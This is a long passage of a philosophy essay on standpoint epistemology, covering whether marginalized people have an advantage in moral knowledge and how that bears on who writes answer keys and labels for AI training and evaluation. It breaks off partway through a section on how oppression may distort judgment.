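# Standpoint Epistemology and the Moral Knowledge of Marginalized Groups

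## What standpoint epistemology claims, and why it matters for morality

Standpoint epistemology is a family of theories about how power affects knowledge. Its central idea is that marginalized people can come to know things, especially about how society treats them, that people with power tend to miss. The theories grew out of Marxism and feminism and have mostly concerned knowledge of society. Whether the idea also holds for knowledge of right and wrong is a newer and less settled question.

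Carmita Wood worked as an administrator at Cornell University in the 1970s. An eminent academic there would brush against her breasts while reaching for papers, and jiggle his crotch when he stood near her desk to look at his mail. *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* (Vanello 2025) takes the story from Miranda Fricker's book *Epistemic Injustice*. If someone had asked at the time whether Wood's workplace was hostile to women, the academic would presumably have said no. A male colleague might have said no in good faith, because he had seen nothing or thought he had seen clumsy flirting. Wood had far better evidence than either man, but she had no word for what was happening to her. When she left the job and claimed unemployment benefits, she could only say that her reasons were personal, and the state turned her down. The phrase "sexual harassment" came later, when she and other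 women at Cornell compared experiences and looked for a name for what they had in common.

### Location, standpoint and the three theses

A social location is a person's place in a society's relations of power, and nobody has to earn one. Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, says three things shape what people understand from their social location: the material conditions of their lives, their relations at work and at home, and the concepts they have for interpreting those conditions and relations. A marginalized group is a set of people who hold less social, economic or political power because of a shared position such as race, sex, class or disability. A standpoint is a critical understanding of their society that people work out from a social location, usually together. Wood had her social location from her first day in the job, but any standpoint she had came out of her conversations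 with the other women.

The most modest of the three theses, the situated knowledge thesis, is that what a person is in a position to know depends partly on social location. Toole (2019), in *From Standpoint Epistemology to Epistemic Oppression*, specifies that for certain propositions, whether a person can come to know them depends on facts about her place in society, which Toole calls "nonepistemic". The thesis is limited to certain propositions because nobody supposes that social location decides who can know that seven is prime. Traditional theories of knowledge count only epistemic features, which make a belief more likely to be true, such as evidence or the reliability of a method. Toole replies that being a woman or being poor, though not itself evidence, can affect what evidence a person meets and whether she recognizes it as evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist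 Standpoint Theory* borrows an example from Terri Elliott in which one person walks up to a building and sees the entrance, while another, in a wheelchair, sees a stack of stairs and no ramp. Neither is misperceiving anything.

The epistemic advantage thesis is the further claim that marginalized people tend to be better placed to know certain things, chiefly about the workings of their own oppression. Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, explains "better placed" with a restaurant bill. Two friends who always split the bill in their heads, and have been right equally often, are equals on the question of what each owes. If one of them has drunk too much, or has guessed without looking at the bill, the other is more likely to be right. Generally, a person has an advantage on a question if she has more of the relevant evidence or handles it more competently. An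 able-bodied designer hired to make a city block accessible has professional training, but may still be worse placed than a disabled resident to say what needs changing. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024) lists several kinds of question the thesis covers: whether an event is a case of oppression, what oppression is like, what causes it, and how to resist it.

According to the achievement thesis, people have to work for a standpoint and do not get one automatically from their social location. This work is usually called consciousness-raising. People meet, find what their experiences have in common, and develop concepts for it. Toole gives an example from her own life. In her last year of high school, a recruiter from a historically Black college came to offer her a scholarship, but after meeting her, he or she handed her a packet of papers and left without going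 through the offer. Toole found this hurtful and could not say why. Years later she learned the word "colorism", Alice Walker's term for treating people of the same race better or worse according to their skin color, and concluded that the recruiter had been surprised to find her so light-skinned. She then began to notice the pattern elsewhere, such as on magazine covers. A concept can thus turn a vague grievance into a judgment that others can examine. However, Toole had to infer the recruiter's motive, and a new concept can also lead people to find a pattern where there is none.

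If a standpoint takes work to achieve, outsiders can presumably do that work too. Toole compares consciousness-raising to a doctor's training and concludes that belonging to a marginalized group is neither necessary nor sufficient for having that group's standpoint. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, likewise holds that men can achieve feminist standpoints. The philosopher Sharon Crasnow, however, called marginalization a necessary condition, which Toole attributes to conflating the advantages of a social location with those of a standpoint. Toole also admits that it is difficult to say who has achieved a standpoint. This is a problem for anyone choosing a jury or a panel of raters, because they can usually find out people's social locations but have no obvious way to check who has achieved a standpoint, which is supposed to matter more.

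### What the view does not claim

Wylie reports agreement on all sides that a workable standpoint theory cannot assume that oppressed people know better simply by being oppressed, or that all women, or all members of any other group, share a fixed nature that gives them a common way of knowing. Critics often attribute the first assumption to standpoint theorists, but Wylie doubts that anyone has ever defended it.

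The advantage also doesn't extend to everything. Wylie relies on the philosopher Uma Narayan, who pointed out that oppressed people are often denied education, and with it the history and theory that would explain how their oppression arose. Workers in a Mexican border factory know intimately how managers squeeze more labor out of them, but they may know little about the movements of capital that brought the factory there from West Virginia and could later take it to Indonesia. Among the questions on the Cardiff list, the thesis therefore looks weakest on the one about causes. In a later paper, *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, Wylie treats the difference that social situation makes as contingent and specific to a problem or domain, so it has to be examined case by case.

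Wylie did look at one case, her own field of archaeology. Research on gender grew rapidly there when women first made up more than a fifth of a generation of archaeologists, and the people who took up the neglected questions were largely women. Yet nearly half of the people at the first conference on the subject, in 1989, disavowed any affiliation with feminism. Location alone, without a developed standpoint, seems to account for much of this research. This supports the advantage thesis and suggests that the achievement thesis should not be read as saying that location is worthless until someone has theorized it.

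Helen Longino and Susan Hekman both raised a more philosophical worry, known as the bias paradox. If all knowledge is situated, from what position can anyone judge one standpoint better than another? Wylie answers that the judgment doesn't require a neutral position. We can compare claims by ordinary standards, such as fit with the evidence, consistency with what else is known, and explanatory power, and then ask which knowers produce claims that do well. This seems a good answer for archaeology or the sociology of work, but it is harder to apply to ethics, where people disagree about what would count as fitting the evidence.

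### Where the idea came from

The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* traces the idea to Hegel, who argued that a slave can arrive at a free consciousness through struggle with the master and through labor that shapes the world. Later readers concluded that slavery is better understood from the slave's position. Marx and Engels, and after them Georg Lukács, applied this to capitalism, arguing that the workers who make the goods have a better starting point for understanding the system than the owners do. In the 1970s and 1980s, feminist theorists, among them the political philosopher Nancy Hartsock, objected that this left out women's unpaid work, including feeding, cleaning up after and raising the workers. A theory based on factory workers' experience can overlook that work almost as easily as one based on owners' experience. Sandra Harding used the idea to advise researchers to begin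 their questions from the lives of marginalized people.

A separate version of the idea developed in Black American thought. In 1903 W. E. B. Du Bois described "double consciousness", the sense of always seeing oneself through the eyes of others. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins found a related double view among Black women who worked as servants in white households and among Black women in universities, whom she called "outsiders within". In both accounts, people with little power have to learn how the powerful think in order to get by, while the powerful mostly don't need to learn how they think. Language in colonial New Zealand followed the same pattern, since Māori people had to learn English but few colonists had to learn Māori.

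Charles Mills asked instead what keeps the powerful from knowing. His term "white ignorance" covers false beliefs and gaps in knowledge that exist because of racial domination (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, *Charles Mills*). White people can have it without being racist, and Black people can have it too. One of his illustrations is Melville's story *Benito Cereno*, in which a visiting captain keeps believing that the whites aboard a slave ship are in charge, despite mounting evidence that they are not. Mills explicitly included ignorance about right and wrong.

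In law, Matsuda made a directly moral claim in *Looking to the Bottom* (1987), arguing that victims of racial oppression have distinct insights into what justice requires. *Introduction by the Editors*, the opening essay of a symposium in her honor, counts her among the founders of critical race theory, a movement of scholars who study how law sustains racial inequality. She contrasted her approach with that of John Rawls, who asked his readers to choose principles of justice while imagining that they did not know whether they would be rich or poor. Matsuda thought that imagining poverty was an inadequate substitute for listening to people who had lived in it. One of her examples is the Japanese American Citizens League, whose members shared a collective memory of the wartime internment camps and, by her account, were among the few to condemn the persecution of Iranians in America during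 the hostage crisis. She did not think such experience reliably produced moral insight, and noted that working-class racism shows how people can be poor without being enlightened.

### Three things a group might know

"Moral knowledge" can mean quite different things, and arguments about standpoint often move between them without notice. A marginalized group might know more about

- non-moral facts that bear on morality, such as how often the academic touched Wood, whether he meant to, and what it cost women at Cornell to complain;
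- how a moral concept applies to a case, for example that his conduct was harassment and not flirting;
- basic moral principles, for example that nobody should have to put up with humiliation to keep a job, and how much weight such a principle deserves against others.

The case that marginalized groups have an advantage in knowing the facts is strong, and hardly anyone would have to give up a favored theory to accept it. The claim that they also have an advantage in applying concepts is more ambitious. Toole, for example, writes that someone with a feminist standpoint may see harassment where another person, who also has the concept, sees harmless flirtation. Most of the moral errors that Mills describes also seem to be errors in applying concepts, since the white Americans he discusses could affirm that all men are equal and still misjudge who counted.

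The dispute is sharpest over basic principles. *Standpoint Moral Epistemology* (2023) defends an advantage in moral knowledge overall. Matsuda suggests something similar when she quotes the poet Audre Lorde, who came back from the Soviet Union impressed that bread was cheap and that everyone she saw seemed to have enough. Matsuda reads this as a judgment, by a writer concerned with the facts of Black poverty, that bread comes before abstract fairness or liberty. The judgment may be a good one, but Lorde also said that she had not seen Siberia or a prison camp, and a former prisoner might have ranked things differently. Experiencing one deprivation does not obviously teach a person how to weigh it against another.

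If marginalized people have an advantage only in knowing the facts, a careful survey could collect what they know and leave the moral judgments to others. If they are also better at applying moral concepts, their judgments are worth having too, and a survey of facts would miss them.

### Unfairness and lost evidence

Leaving people out of a decision can be objectionable for two separate reasons. It can wrong them, and it can deprive everyone else of moral evidence, meaning anything that should change how confident people are that an act or practice is right or wrong. Suppose a city bars wheelchair users from a panel that will decide what it owes disabled residents, but a wheelchair users' association sends in a full account of its members' experiences and judgments, and the panel considers all of it. The city has treated the people it barred unfairly, though the panel may have lost no evidence.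 Now suppose the city picks the panel by a fair lottery that happens to select no wheelchair users, and nobody writes in. The lottery has wronged no one, but the panel may never learn about a missing ramp.

In practice, unfairness and the loss of evidence often go together, and Mills's account of testimony helps explain why the loss can last. When a dominant group regards another as dishonest or unintelligent, it does not ask for that group's testimony, or it discounts it. The people best able to correct the dominant group's mistaken beliefs then cannot do so, and its members notice nothing wrong. Including people in a decision may answer the complaint of unfairness, but it recovers the lost evidence only if what they say can change the result.

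### Answer keys, tests and labels

People can be excluded from moral judgment in at least three ways. They may have no part in writing the answer key, the judgments that examiners use to mark a test or a company uses to score its raters. They may be unable to take the test, or they may take it and fail. Critics of rule by the knowledgeable raise the demographic objection here, that those who pass may share hidden biases which cancel the benefit of their knowledge. Finally, people may be missing from the group that supplies the labels, the thousands of small verdicts on which AI developers train their systems. Exclusion from the answer key is probably the hardest to notice, because anyone who sees what its writers missed will be marked wrong.

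An annotator, or rater, is a person paid to label or score examples used to train or evaluate an AI system. To build a filter for abusive comments, a company might have five annotators mark each of many thousands of comments as abusive or acceptable, and keep the majority's answer. A training program then gradually adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs come close to those answers. For chatbots, raters commonly compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a second model, called a reward model, which gives each reply a score *r*. The predicted chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)), so equal scores mean an even chance and a one-point lead means about 73 percent. The developers then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly.

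Developers also rely on human judgments to evaluate the trained model. They hold back some labeled examples and count how often the model agrees with the labels. When they use one AI model to grade another, they often check the grader against human raters first. The labels are therefore used both to train the model and to test it. If none of the annotators recognized a word as a slur, a filter trained on their labels will learn to let it through, and a test labeled by the same people will count that as correct.

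## How being wronged could teach a person what is wrong

Marginalized people can have an advantage in moral knowledge only if something about their lives gives them more of the relevant evidence or makes them better at handling it. Philosophers have proposed at least five ways this could happen. Marginalized people encounter certain wrongs more often, have stronger reasons to understand them, and know others who have encountered them too. They also have to understand the powerful as well as themselves, and they may feel that something is wrong even when they don't believe it is.

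### Exposure, motive and company

The argument from exposure is the simplest:

1. Marginalized people undergo and witness certain wrongs far more often than other people do.
2. Each episode is evidence about how those wrongs happen and what they do to people.
3. A person with more of the relevant evidence on a question is more likely to be right about it.
4. So marginalized people are more likely to be right about those wrongs.

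Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, retell an example of Toole's that fits this pattern. Black women living in a poor part of town say that a white policeman raped them. Of two women who hear the news, Moira is Black and believes the accusers, while June is white and assumes that they are lying. Moira knows that a Black woman may not report a rape because she expects nobody to believe her, so she treats a missing police report as weak evidence against the accusation. But this is a fact about reporting, and Moira could tell it to June in one sentence, though June might not believe it.

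Repeated exposure may also train attention. Toole takes from the philosopher Quill Kukla the idea of a "second nature", a habit of attention that people develop when the same pattern keeps turning up in their lives. But victims can't see some patterns from their own experience alone. A woman passed over for promotion knows what happened to her, but she needs the personnel records, which the managers hold, to find out whether the firm generally passes over women.

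The argument from motive is that people who suffer from an injustice lose more by misunderstanding it, so they look harder, while people who benefit from it have a reason not to look. This only works if looking harder leads to the truth, which is doubtful. Patients who badly want to understand their illness sometimes end up with a quack. Somebody who can't afford to leave a bad job may find it easier to believe the boss is fair. The philosopher Lidal Dror counts such pressures toward comfortable beliefs among the reasons to doubt the advantage thesis. Dular and Ward reply, in *The Harms of the Internalized Oppression Worry*, that people at the top have even more to gain from believing the arrangement is fair.

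Contact with others in the same position can correct some of this. One bad experience might be bad luck, but ten people who compare experiences can find out whether the same thing has happened to all of them. A Cardiff University blog post lists networks of people in the same position as a separate source of advantage, because their members learn from others who are well placed. The comparison helps only if the ten accounts are separate pieces of evidence, which they are not if nine of the people are repeating what the tenth told them.

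In *Epistemic advantage on the margin*, Wu (2022) simulated networks of people learning from one another, in which a dominant group ignored or discounted what a marginalized group reported. In these simulations, the marginalized group gained several epistemic advantages because of who listened to whom, and its members didn't have to suffer anything to gain them.

A group can also benefit from marginalized members without those members being better judges than anyone else. A planning panel might improve when a wheelchair user joins it simply because she notices different things from the other members. Jeong (2024) distinguishes this diversity argument from the advantage thesis, the causal claim that subjugation improves people's capacity for inquiry. Evidence that mixed groups do better therefore does not by itself support the advantage thesis.

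### Understanding the powerful

Like Du Bois and Collins, the writer bell hooks described a double view. She grew up Black in a small Kentucky town and wrote that her community watched both the center and the margin and understood both. If two views of a society reveal more than one view does, people who have to keep both in mind should know more about that society. Toole adds that these people have two sets of concepts, the ones everybody learns and the ones they have developed to describe their own experience. People in the dominant group tend to have only the first set, so they overlook what the second set would help them notice.

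However, a person can know how someone thinks without knowing that he is mistaken. A butler may read his employer's moods well and still share his prejudices. The double view seems most useful for questions about intentions and pretexts. For example, an applicant who has had to study the people who do the hiring may have a fair idea of what they mean when they say a candidate wouldn't fit in, and what they mean can determine whether the rejection was discrimination.

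### Feelings that conflict with beliefs

A woman gets a compliment on her looks in a meeting. She has learned from everyone around her that she should feel flattered, but she feels uneasy. The philosopher Alison Jaggar called emotions that clash with what a person has learned she should feel "outlaw emotions". Walter and Mossner argue that the clash is itself evidence that something is wrong with what she has learned. Uma Narayan went further, holding that oppressed people's emotional responses to oppression are part of their knowledge.

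The argument depends on the claim that emotions can be right or wrong about the world. On Vanello's account, anger at a remark involves judging the remark offensive, and the anger typically goes away if the remark turns out to have been harmless. So anger is open to reasons, unlike a headache. If some of these judgments are correct, and victims of a wrong are more likely to have the fitting emotion, then victims have a source of moral evidence that bystanders lack.

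The philosopher Amia Srinivasan calls anger apt when it responds to a real injustice, even if showing it would only make things worse for the angry person. A worker who would lose her job for shouting at her boss has a good reason to keep quiet, but that is no reason to think her anger is mistaken. Srinivasan compares apt anger to the appreciation of beauty. A tourist can know from a guidebook that a building is beautiful without appreciating its beauty, and someone can likewise know that a law is unjust without feeling its injustice. If the comparison is right, apt anger adds something to the knowledge that an act is unjust but isn't necessary for that knowledge.

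But people who are in the wrong have strong feelings too. Walter and Mossner consider committed white supremacists who think integration is corrupting, withdraw from integrated schools and workplaces, and feel ridiculed and excluded. They reply that these people meet disapproval because they are doing something bad, whereas women face the demand to always be cheerful only because they are women. This is a good reply, but anyone who gives it must already know that segregation is wrong. A person can learn from an outlaw emotion that her feelings and beliefs conflict, but she still has to work out which of them to give up.

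In Vanello's account, people do that work together. They compare what they felt with what happened, look for features their experiences share, and argue about whether those features justify the feeling. Carmita Wood and the other women at Cornell did something like this, and they produced descriptions of conduct that someone who had never shared the feeling could check.

### Toole on peers and training

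Toole borrows her account of advantage from a debate about disagreement between equals. In the restaurant case, two friends split a bill, and one works out that each owes $43 while the other gets $45. How much either should doubt her own answer depends on whether they are epistemic peers, meaning that before they disagreed, they were equally likely to get that kind of question right. Toole points out that nobody objects to treating mechanics, weather forecasters or cancer doctors as better placed than other people to answer questions about their own subjects. She concludes that critics of the advantage thesis accept the idea of an advantage and object only to the suggestion that marginalization could produce one.

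Another reason to hesitate in moral cases is that track records are harder to check. The friends can count how often each was right over years of dinners, but nobody can rate another person's moral track record without relying on some moral judgments of their own. People could start from past errors they agree on, such as the defenses of slavery, but the rating will still be much less certain than it is for mental arithmetic.

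Toole also divides the advantages into two groups. The first group is what a social location can bring, namely more evidence, habits of attention and the double view, and she thinks a person has to be marginalized to gain these. She reserves the word "privilege" for the second group, which comes with a standpoint, and thinks consciousness-raising is both necessary and sufficient for it, whatever a person's social location. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, defends a similar separation, arguing that a critical standpoint is a means of interpreting marginalized people's beliefs, not a reason to simply accept them.

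Consciousness-raising is supposed to work like medical training. Suppose a patient and a doctor both read in the patient's file that she has anxiety, a fast heartbeat and a flushed face. The patient suspects panic attacks. The doctor, who has more concepts and more practice using them, infers high blood pressure. Toole follows the philosopher Alvin Goldman in taking expertise to include both knowledge and the skill to answer new questions with it. She thinks consciousness-raising supplies both. Her model of a marginalized standpoint is the Combahee River Collective, a group of Black lesbian feminists who in 1977 published a statement on what both the white-led feminist movement and the male-dominated Black nationalist movement had missed.

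In the medical case, a blood pressure cuff can show whether the doctor was right. No instrument can check the results of consciousness-raising, which makes it hard to accept that consciousness-raising is sufficient for knowledge. Toole describes it as a triumph over bad ideology, meaning ways of thinking that hide oppression and so help sustain it. If a group's meetings count as consciousness-raising only when the members come out seeing more clearly, then consciousness-raising is bound to produce knowledge, but outsiders can't tell which groups have achieved it. If every group that meets, compares grievances and invents words for them counts, then an online forum of men who blame women for their loneliness counts too.

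### Dror's argument that outsiders can catch up

Dror agrees that oppressed people tend to know more about their own oppression, but thinks this advantage is contingent because it comes from evidence and motives that they usually have and that other people could acquire. Vanello, Walter and Mossner quote Dror's 2023 article at length to dispute it.

Dror considers where an advantage might come from. Anyone willing to seek out evidence and motivation can get them. An outsider can join a picket line, volunteer with an organization that helps vulnerable women, or work as an activist for racial justice. Dror thinks historians and social scientists are best placed to understand social marginalization, because they can study it systematically and have not been misled by living under it. Outsiders can also acquire know-how, including the ability to spot subtle forms of oppression, recognize oppression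 in new settings, and draw good inferences about it.

The remaining possibility is that a person learns from the experience itself. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every scientific fact about color but has never seen red. Most people feel that she would learn something when she first saw it. Dror imagines Jane, a white expert on the Black civil rights movement who has all the facts about anti-Black oppression that a person can get without being Black. Jane doesn't know what it feels like to be oppressed as a Black person, but Dror denies that she therefore has a worse understanding of how racism operates in the United States.

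Dror holds that oppression is wrong largely because of "objective features about the ways in which people are treated", such as unequal treatment or limits on their freedom. A law that keeps Black citizens from voting is wrong whether or not a particular citizen feels humiliated by it, and Jane can learn what the law does by reading it. Since feelings don't make most claims about oppression true, having those feelings doesn't put a person in a much better position to know whether the claims are true.

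Dror allows one exception, the "negative affect advantage". Some claims are true partly because of how somebody feels, for example that a joke at the office party was hurtful. The person who felt hurt knows this first. But according to Dror, her advantage lasts only until she tells someone, because her feelings then become "shared evidence". It matters that she was hurt, and perhaps how much, but not exactly what it felt like.

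Dror cares about this partly because it bears on blame. If privileged people could have known about oppression, they can't use their position as an excuse for ignorance. But Dror concedes that they have a reasonable excuse for knowing less if catching up would take a great deal of time and labor.

The argument is convincing for laws, wages and police statistics, but less so for small acts between people, where much of the wrong may lie in what the act conveys. Jane is also a very unusual outsider. She owes much of her knowledge to the autobiographies, stories and letters of Black people, so even if she now knows as much as they do, she depended on them to learn it.

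### Whether some knowledge stays out of reach

Walter and Mossner think that Dror's conclusion is too weak. They hold that some knowledge of oppression depends on feeling and that members of dominant groups cannot fully acquire it, however hard they try. They cite Julia Serano, a writer who lived as a man before her transition. She had known that men harassed women, but had assumed that the men were expressing sexual interest in a rude, adolescent way. She fully understood what being harassed was like only when men began to treat her as a woman, some with venom and fury in their voices and faces. Her case is useful because she had been treated both as a man and as a woman, and because the new experience corrected her belief about what the men were doing, as well as showing her how their conduct felt. But she is only one person, and men can now learn about her experience from her written account.

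Walter and Mossner's main argument is that Dror treats claims about oppression as "objectively analyzable", although the same remark can be flirting or harassment depending on how the person receiving it experiences it. They cite European Union law, under which sexual conduct is harassment only if it is intimidating, hostile, degrading, humiliating or offensive, and they say this depends partly on how people experience it, or can experience it. If the test is how the woman who received the remark experienced it, she is the first to know, which is the exception Dror allows, but if the test is how someone could experience it, a judge who has never been harassed can apply it after hearing enough evidence.

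Walter and Mossner also doubt that testimony could teach an outsider the whole concept of harassment. Suppose a man learns from women that groping, catcalling and standing too close are typically harassment. He sees another man's gaze rest on a woman's chest for a moment too long, and has to add an item to his list. The next day a senior woman puts her hand on a junior colleague's arm and tells her that with lips like hers she could get away with anything. He can't tell whether this is a compliment, an overture or a warning about what the company values. They argue that no list would be long enough, because the cases share no outward feature, and that people with the right emotional history recognize them as a single pattern.

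This seems right about lists, but people rarely learn concepts from them. Children learn what an apology is from examples and corrections, and a counselor who has listened to hundreds of women may be good at recognizing new cases of harassment without being able to define it. Walter and Mossner also accept that marginalized people with different histories can disagree about whether a remark was a microaggression (a small slight that expresses a wider prejudice). So the feeling of recognition can be wrong, or at least can't settle the matter when two people feel differently.

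Part of the dispute is about what "in principle" means. Walter and Mossner point out that if mathematicians stopped sharing their results, Jane could still work them out for herself, but if Black people stopped talking about their lives, she could not learn what they know by reasoning or by living through it. This is a good argument that outsiders need testimony, but it doesn't show that anything remains out of reach once they have it, and Dror's argument already assumes that they will. The philosopher Michael Hannon makes the same point as a dilemma. He argues that if the claim is that outsiders can't know anything marginalized people learn from their standpoint, it is false, and if it is only that they can't know everything, it is trivial, since nobody fully shares anyone else's perspective. Walter and Mossner reply that outsiders will fail to recognize some instances of oppression, which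 wouldn't be trivial. But imagined cases can't settle the empirical question of whether careful outsiders still miss such instances after years of listening.

A similar experience might help a person partly understand a wrong they haven't suffered. Martina Fürst adopts Yuri Cath's distinction between the "Gold Standard" of knowing what an experience is like, which requires having had it, and the "Silver Standard", which requires having had one sufficiently similar. A woman who has been disbelieved because she is a woman might use that experience to imagine how an asylum seeker feels when officials don't believe him. Walter and Mossner warn that such experiences don't combine like building blocks. A Black man who knows what it is like to be stared at by white people doesn't therefore know how men's stares feel to his wife, who is both Black and a woman.

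As Walter and Mossner observe, the two sides differ little in practice. Tilton rejects the idea that social position makes ignorance inevitable for anyone, but also thinks that reaching a marginalized standpoint may not be feasible for most members of dominant groups, so the advantage of marginalized groups can be large and long-lasting even if it is contingent.

### The survivor and the historian

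Vanello makes a narrower claim, and says explicitly that people who have suffered a wrong are not in a better position overall than those who haven't. They have one kind of understanding that others lack. Vanello compares a survivor of the Holocaust with a historian who was born later. The historian can explain things that the survivor may not know, for example how the Holocaust grew out of antisemitism that was widespread in Europe long before. Nevertheless, nobody would think that a school which had invited a survivor could send in a historian instead and lose nothing. Vanello's explanation of the difference comes to this:

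1. Some wrongs force the victim to rebuild her sense of who she is as someone to whom this happened, and that is painful.
2. This pain is part of what makes the act wrong.
3. Only someone who has gone through it fully understands what the pain is like.
4. So only she fully understands that part of the wrong.

After a Christmas party, the academic cornered Wood in an elevator and kissed her. She began taking the stairs, developed pains in her back and neck, and lost feeling in her right thumb. When a transfer didn't come through, she left the job she had held for eight years. Someone told only about the kisses would know that the academic had done wrong, but would have little idea how serious the wrong was.

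Dror could accept all this as knowledge of what it is like to be hurt, but deny that it is knowledge of the wrong. Vanello answers that the two kinds of knowledge come together. To explain her feelings, Wood had to point to actual events, which count as reasons for those feelings only under a description such as "degrading". If all that mattered was that a victim had been hurt, her reaction would reliably signal a wrong, as a smoke alarm signals smoke, without her understanding it.

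The second premise is open to question. Pain can follow from treatment that isn't wrong. A man rightly convicted of fraud may find it very painful to think of himself as a convict. An act can also be wrong when this pain never comes, as when a doctor gropes an unconscious patient who never finds out. But Vanello needs only the claim that when a wrong act causes this pain, the pain is part of what is wrong with it, and that seems right.

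But two of Vanello's own cases suggest that the victim learns only how the act wrongs her, not that it is wrong. In one, a bus passenger who has never experienced sexual harassment sees a man rubbing himself against a woman and knows at once that it is wrong. In the other, before Wood had the concept of sexual harassment, she might not have been able to say even that anyone had wronged her. Suffering an act therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for knowing that it is wrong.

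Still, people sometimes need to know how an act affects others to judge whether it is wrong at all. A prison might strip-search every visitor to keep out drugs. An official who thinks of the search as two unpleasant minutes may find it justified. If visitors tell him that they relived it for months and stopped coming to see their sons, the harm may turn out to outweigh the benefit. In such cases survivors have evidence about whether the act is wrong, though they can give much of it to others by describing what happened to them.

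Vanello quotes the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who wrote that sufferers of evil are equally qualified to attest to their suffering but far from equally able to explain it to those who weren't there. Vanello would treat those who can explain it as moral trainers, who teach others to recognize the same wrong elsewhere. An example is the group of Holocaust survivors who urged voters to reject the far right before the European elections of June 2024. The argument seems to go too far here, because judging whether a present-day party resembles those of the 1930s requires comparing them, and a historian may well be the better guide to that.

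### From oppression to morality in general

The claims so far concern wrongs that marginalized people themselves suffer. Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, defines a Moral Epistemic Privilege thesis, on which marginalization can be a source of some moral advantage, and leaves open how much. Nicole Dular, in *Standpoint Moral Epistemology*, argues for the much stronger conclusion that marginalized people have an advantage in moral knowledge overall, including knowledge of moral facts unrelated to what is wrong with systems of domination.

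Dular first connects marginalization with morality through feminist ethics and non-ideal ethics, which starts from the unjust world we live in instead of a perfectly just society. She then argues that moral knowledge requires certain skills and that marginalized people are more likely to have them. In her view, they have better access to evidence, are better at telling which considerations matter morally and how much weight each deserves, and are more competent with the concepts that moral questions involve.

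Suppose a supermarket changes its workers' shifts at a day's notice. The workers have evidence about the change because they know what it does to their childcare and rent. A manager may think childcare is a private matter with no bearing on a schedule, in which case the workers are better at telling which considerations are relevant. They may also judge more accurately how much a lost evening matters compared with the money saved, and whether "flexible" fairly describes the arrangement. Here the workers plausibly have the advantage in all the skills Dular identifies.

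It is much less clear that the workers would also be better at judging whether it is wrong to eat meat, or to lie to a dying friend who asks whether his children have forgiven him. The evidence they gathered in the supermarket doesn't bear on those questions. Dular's conclusion follows only if the sorting and weighing are general skills that people carry from one moral question to another. They might instead be tied to the situations in which people learned them. Vanello also thinks that victims have something to teach, but limits it, at least initially, to the particular wrong they suffered, and says that extending it to other wrongs would take further argument.

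Dular's claim is about what is more likely, so a rich person with excellent judgment or a poor person with none would not refute it, and a few well-chosen cases can't establish it. Establishing it would require comparing many people's judgments on questions outside their own oppression, along with some agreement about which judgments were right.

### Facts, concepts and principles

Exposure and contact with fellow sufferers mainly support an advantage in knowing non-moral facts, such as how often something happens and how it affects people. They also help with applying moral concepts, once people have compared enough cases to see which ones belong together. The double view supports knowledge of what the powerful intend, which helps people judge whether a concept such as discrimination applies. Emotions bear most directly on applying concepts, since an outlaw emotion is often the first sign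 that "compliment" is the wrong word. The pain Vanello describes is also evidence of how much harm an act does. Motive has the weakest support of the five. It gives people a reason to inquire, but whether they learn anything depends on the evidence they find and how well they resist the answers that would suit them.

The claim that being wronged gives people an advantage has less support for knowledge of basic moral principles than for the other two kinds of knowledge. The best argument for it is probably Dular's point about weight, because someone who has gone hungry may know better than a philosopher how bad hunger is. But ranking one good above another requires weighing both, and few people have gone without both.

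Experience sometimes changes people's principles. A man who has always thought that the unemployed deserve little help might change his mind when his factory closes. If he used to believe that anyone who tried could find work, he has learned a fact, and his principle may be the same as before. If he used to believe that people deserve little help even when they are out of work through no fault of their own, his principle has changed. But he now stands to gain from the new principle, and losing his job doesn't show him whether he understands the matter better or has only adopted the view that suits his interests.

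## Whether oppression also distorts moral judgment

The laid-off man may have adopted a principle because it suits him, but people at the bottom of a society sometimes accept principles that serve other people's interests. If years of bad treatment teach a woman that she deserves it, her experience has made her a worse judge of that treatment. This counts against the advantage thesis in the kind of case where it seemed strongest.

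### Learning to want less

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story to explain adaptive preferences, which people form when they stop wanting what they can't have. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on Elster's account, this happens unconsciously, in reaction to the pain of an unreachable desire. The fox's opinion is a poor reason to give the grapes to somebody else, since he holds it only because he expected to get none.

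The economist Amartya Sen noticed something similar in deprived people who trim their desires to what seems feasible. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum talked to women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who had no electricity, teachers or buses and did not think this was bad, because they had never known anything else. Her *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) concludes that some of people's actual preferences are a bad basis for social policy. Unlike the fox in the fable, who knew about the grapes but could not reach them, these women might change their minds if they visited a village with a bus.

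Preferences are different from moral judgments. A woman may not want a job but still think a law that keeps her out of work is unjust. Adaptation damages her moral judgment only if she also stops thinking the law is unjust.

Adapted preferences are also hard to distinguish from considered ones. Nussbaum measures preferences against a list of central capabilities, which are things everyone should be able to do or be. This lets whoever writes the list overrule the people who hold the preferences. Elster looks only at how a preference arose, so an observer could ask whether a person would keep it if the option they lacked became available. Disabled people often rate their own lives higher than outsiders expect, which raises the same question of whether their judgments are adapted or considered.

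### Exhaustion and hopelessness

The philosopher José Medina thinks oppression tends to make people better inquirers, because people whom nobody treats as authorities learn humility, and those who have to anticipate threats become curious and open-minded. He thinks privileged people, whom others rarely correct, tend to be arrogant, lazy and closed-minded. *Epistemic Hopelessness and Other Vices of Oppression* (Engelstad, 2025) replies that oppression can produce some of the same faults through different causes. Someone who hears all her life that she is inferior may defer too readily to the people above her. Someone with two jobs may be too tired to question the usual explanation of why she is poor. False explanations can also be comforting. Susan Brison, a philosopher who survived a rape and attempted murder, wrote that blaming yourself can be less painful than believing that you could be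 attacked at any time simply for being a woman.

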